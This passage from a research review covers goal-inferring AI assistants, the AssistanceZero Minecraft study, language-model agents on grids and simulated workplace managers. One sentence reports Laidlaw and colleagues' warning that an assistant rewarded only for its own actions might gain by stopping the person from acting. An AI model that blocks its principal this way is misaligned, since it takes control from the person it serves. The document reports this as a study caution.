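When two people play online, network delay can make the game hard to control. The Multi-User Gymnasium can run a copy of the game in each player's browser, with both copies starting from the same random seed. Each browser carries out its own player's move immediately and predicts the other player's, by default repeating their last action. If the actual move differs, the browser returns to the last confirmed state and replays the steps since then. This works only if the environment always produces the same result from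 the same seed and moves.

As a demonstration, McDonald and Gonzalez trained an Overcooked agent by self-play and recruited people online to play 20 episodes with either the agent or another person. After they excluded inactive participants, 23 people paired with the agent and 18 pairs of people remained. Two copies of the agent delivered about 7.5 dishes per episode, substantially more than the agent and a person did. This matches what Carroll and colleagues found in 2019. Pairs of people improved steadily over the 20 episodes, but people playing with the agent did not.

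McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that the agent can do most of the work alone, so a person's improvement hardly shows in the score. The cap on bonus payments may also have contributed. Participants received 3 cents per dish up to $1.50, which a team reaches after 50 dishes, or an average of 2.5 per episode. People with a productive partner may have had no further financial reason to improve for much of the experiment.

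McDonald and Gonzalez recruited the two groups separately and present the study as a demonstration of the tools, so differences between the groups should be interpreted cautiously. They used two games, Overcooked and a volleyball game, and neither gives one player a private goal. The tools could support a study with a private goal, but the designer would have to hide it both on the screen of the person playing the assistant and in the agent's observations.

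### From two goals to a house

The fruit game has two possible goals, so even a poor assistant is right half the time. Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether an assistant can still help when there are about $10^{400}$ possible goals. In their Minecraft task, only the principal sees the plan of the house. The world is a three-dimensional grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, with ten types of block, counting air. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. An agent has more than 20,000 possible actions, although most are invalid at any moment.

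The first assistant was trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. It easily learned to build a house when it knew the plan, but gave no useful help when it didn't. The joint reward depends partly on what the human does, and even a sensible guess about the plan sometimes loses a point. Early in training, most of the assistant's placements are wrong, so it learns to build little or nothing, much as the agents in Goal Cycle learned to stop after one tile.

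Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions and adding a training signal for placing correct blocks helped slightly. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that the first change could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing an action:

1. A neural network reads the history of the game and predicts which type of block belongs in each cell and what the human will do next.
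2. A search procedure simulates possible sequences of moves, using these predictions to fill in the human's actions and the rewards.
3. The assistant chooses an action based on the search.
4. Training adjusts the network towards the actions the search preferred, the actual plan and what the human actually did.

As in the shape game, an action that is right with probability $p$ is worth $2p - 1$ points on average. The assistant can therefore start with parts of the house it is fairly sure of, such as the foundation, and leave the decorations until it knows more.

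Laidlaw and colleagues tested the methods on 1,000 episodes with new houses and a program that imitated human builders:

| Assistant | House completed | Human model's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | none present |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Switching off the search after training didn't change these results, so the assistant's advantage over PPO doesn't come from extra computation during the test.

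### Which imitation of a person?

The assistant has to train with a substitute for a person. Woodward and colleagues used a principal trained by reinforcement learning, but Laidlaw and colleagues argue that such principals can behave very differently from people. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight substitutes: two that learned to maximise reward, three that learned to copy human actions, and three that combined copying with planning. For the copying, they used 18 recorded episodes from five people. In half of the episodes, an experienced player acted as the assistant.

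The reward-maximising models predicted people's actions badly and built much too fast, completing about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, compared with 25 per cent for people. The models that only copied people predicted actions well but built too slowly, probably because small errors added up. The best of these completed 71 per cent in 20 minutes, while people completed 95 per cent. Combining copying with planning gave good predictions and a realistic speed, with 26 per cent completed after three minutes and 91 per cent after 20.

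Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all eight models. Assistants trained with reward-maximising models did worst overall, and those trained with the combined models did best.

This result gives another possible reason for the wrong choices in the fruit game. People and the trained principal scored similarly there, but they may have made different moves. A person might walk past a lemon out of inattention, whereas the trained principal would do so only if plums were the target. Laidlaw and colleagues also kept the human model fixed while the assistant learned, so the two could not develop new conventions together. The drawback is that the model also could not learn to teach this particular assistant.

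### Sixteen people build houses

Laidlaw and colleagues recruited 16 people and gave each a different house to build five times. After a practice round, each person built the house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, and with a human expert. The order varied between participants because people get faster when they build the same house again. Nobody told them which assistant they had.

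On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the helpfulness of the assistants as follows, with 90 per cent confidence intervals:

| Assistant | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Trained to imitate an expert | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Human expert | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

People also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone, although the test was one-sided with a 5 per cent threshold, which is a fairly weak standard. With the simulated person, an assistant of this kind had cut the number of actions from 245 to 179, or about 27 per cent.

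The study is stronger evidence than the fruit game that goal inference can work with people when there are many possible goals. But it involved only 16 people, who all compared the assistant with the same human expert, so the gap between 3.1 and 4.0 partly reflects that expert's skill.

Participants particularly liked how the assistant responded to corrections. When a person broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant often broke the other wrong ones too. This makes mistakes much less serious than in the fruit game, where the person can't put back a fruit the assistant has taken. A builder can undo a wrong block with one action and also tell the assistant something about the plan by doing so. Part of AssistanceZero's success may therefore come from mistakes being easy to undo, which researchers could check by making blocks permanent.

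### Language models with a limited view

Language models bring general knowledge to a grid without having trained on it, so they might be expected to cope better with unfamiliar situations. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, tested five of them on a grid where an agent has to collect three keys and leave through a door. It sees five by five cells around itself, sometimes with errors, and can use energy to see further for one step. Hazards spread, the agent is sometimes moved to another cell, and its actions become less reliable over time. The success rates over 50 episodes per grid size were:

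| Model | 6×6 | 8×8 | 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Every model did worse on the largest grid than on the smallest, but two of the five did better at 10×10 than at 8×8. With 50 episodes, a success rate of 40 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so many of the differences between models could be due to chance. Developers have also released stronger models since, so the figures don't show what language models can do now.

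The study doesn't isolate the effect of the limited view, because the window stayed the same size throughout and a larger grid also means longer routes and more time for hazards to spread. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested several other difficulties one at a time, but with only five episodes per setting.

GPT-5 mini used more of its early actions to gather information than the other leading models, and it took the fewest steps on every grid size. However, the step counts cover only successful episodes, so a model that succeeds mainly on easy layouts will look efficient. Similarly, the assistant in the fruit game looks better when the games with the wrong fruit are excluded.

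Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used fully visible grids for their main experiments because agents had trouble with limited views in early tests. In those tests, the agent could see three cells in each direction unless a wall blocked its view, and every cell it had seen stayed on the map. GPT-OSS-20B still retraced its steps for no reason, walked into walls and headed for dead ends already visible on the map. More reasoning effort didn't help. GPT-5.1-Thinking avoided the walls but made the other mistakes.

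The map recorded what the agent had seen, so forgetting the layout can't explain these mistakes. The models' written reasoning dealt almost entirely with the next step from the current position and rarely with earlier moves. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the models had not been trained on similar problems. They report no success rates for these tests, so it isn't clear how often the mistakes occurred.

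Their main experiments also raise a problem for assistants that infer goals from movement. On a fully visible grid, GPT-OSS-20B picked up a useless key in 17 per cent of attempts. When two equally short routes led to the goal, it took the one with the useless key 67 per cent of the time. An assistant watching could easily conclude that getting the key was one of the agent's goals.

Both studies used a single agent, so they don't test whether a language model can assist a principal it only partly sees. MindZero tested language models as assistants but gave them a picture of the principal's whole path.

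### Managing a simulated workplace

Research on delegation has moved further from grids than research on most of the other subjects. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) presents 20 simulated workplace projects, such as a marketing campaign and a contract negotiation. A manager based on GPT-5 divides the work among AI workers and simulated human workers. The manager serves a stakeholder, the principal, whose preferences may be partly hidden and may change.

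They compared a manager that reasoned about its next action at every step with one that assigned every task at the start, and with one that had to take randomly selected actions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average results were:

| Manager | Goals achieved | Rules followed |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Decides step by step | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Assigns everything at the start | 0.50 | 0.48 |

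Assigning everything at the start achieved more of the goals and was faster in 16 of the 20 projects, because work could continue without waiting for the manager. Deciding step by step did better at following rules. Masters and colleagues conclude that a manager's interventions can do harm, which fits Fuchs and colleagues' argument for intervening only when necessary. But Masters and colleagues limited every manager to 100 actions, which restricts a manager that acts at every step much more than one that assigns everything at the start.

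The step-by-step manager completed 80 per cent of the tasks it created but achieved only 31 per cent of the goals, so counting completed tasks would have made its delegation look much more successful than it was.

### What researchers have tried outside small grids

The evidence from other settings is uneven:

| Finding on small grids | Tests in other settings |
|---|---|
| An assistant can infer a hidden goal by watching | People in the Minecraft task, and a program in MindZero's simulated household |
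| A manager can learn which agent should act | Simulated driving |
| A principal can learn how much to pay for hidden effort | Maths problems, with a language model that didn't learn as the worker |
| An assistant can ask a question by coming into view | Woodward and colleagues used only a small L-shaped grid |
| A principal can inform an assistant by standing still | Woodward and colleagues used only small grids with a movement penalty |
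| Increasing one agent's empowerment can harm a bystander | Yang and colleagues used only grids |

Signals that depend on timing or stillness may be the hardest to carry over to people. In experiment 1B, the principal stood still for a reason, but people also stand still because they are thinking or have stopped paying attention. McDonald and Gonzalez excluded six of the 29 people who played with their agent because they were almost completely inactive or had left the web page.

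Suppose that when squares are the target, a person steps onto an adjacent square unless she is distracted, which happens 20 per cent of the time. If she stays put, an assistant that started with even odds should put the probability that circles are the target at about 83 per cent. An assistant trained only with an attentive principal would put it at 100 per cent and collect the wrong objects in one out of six such cases.
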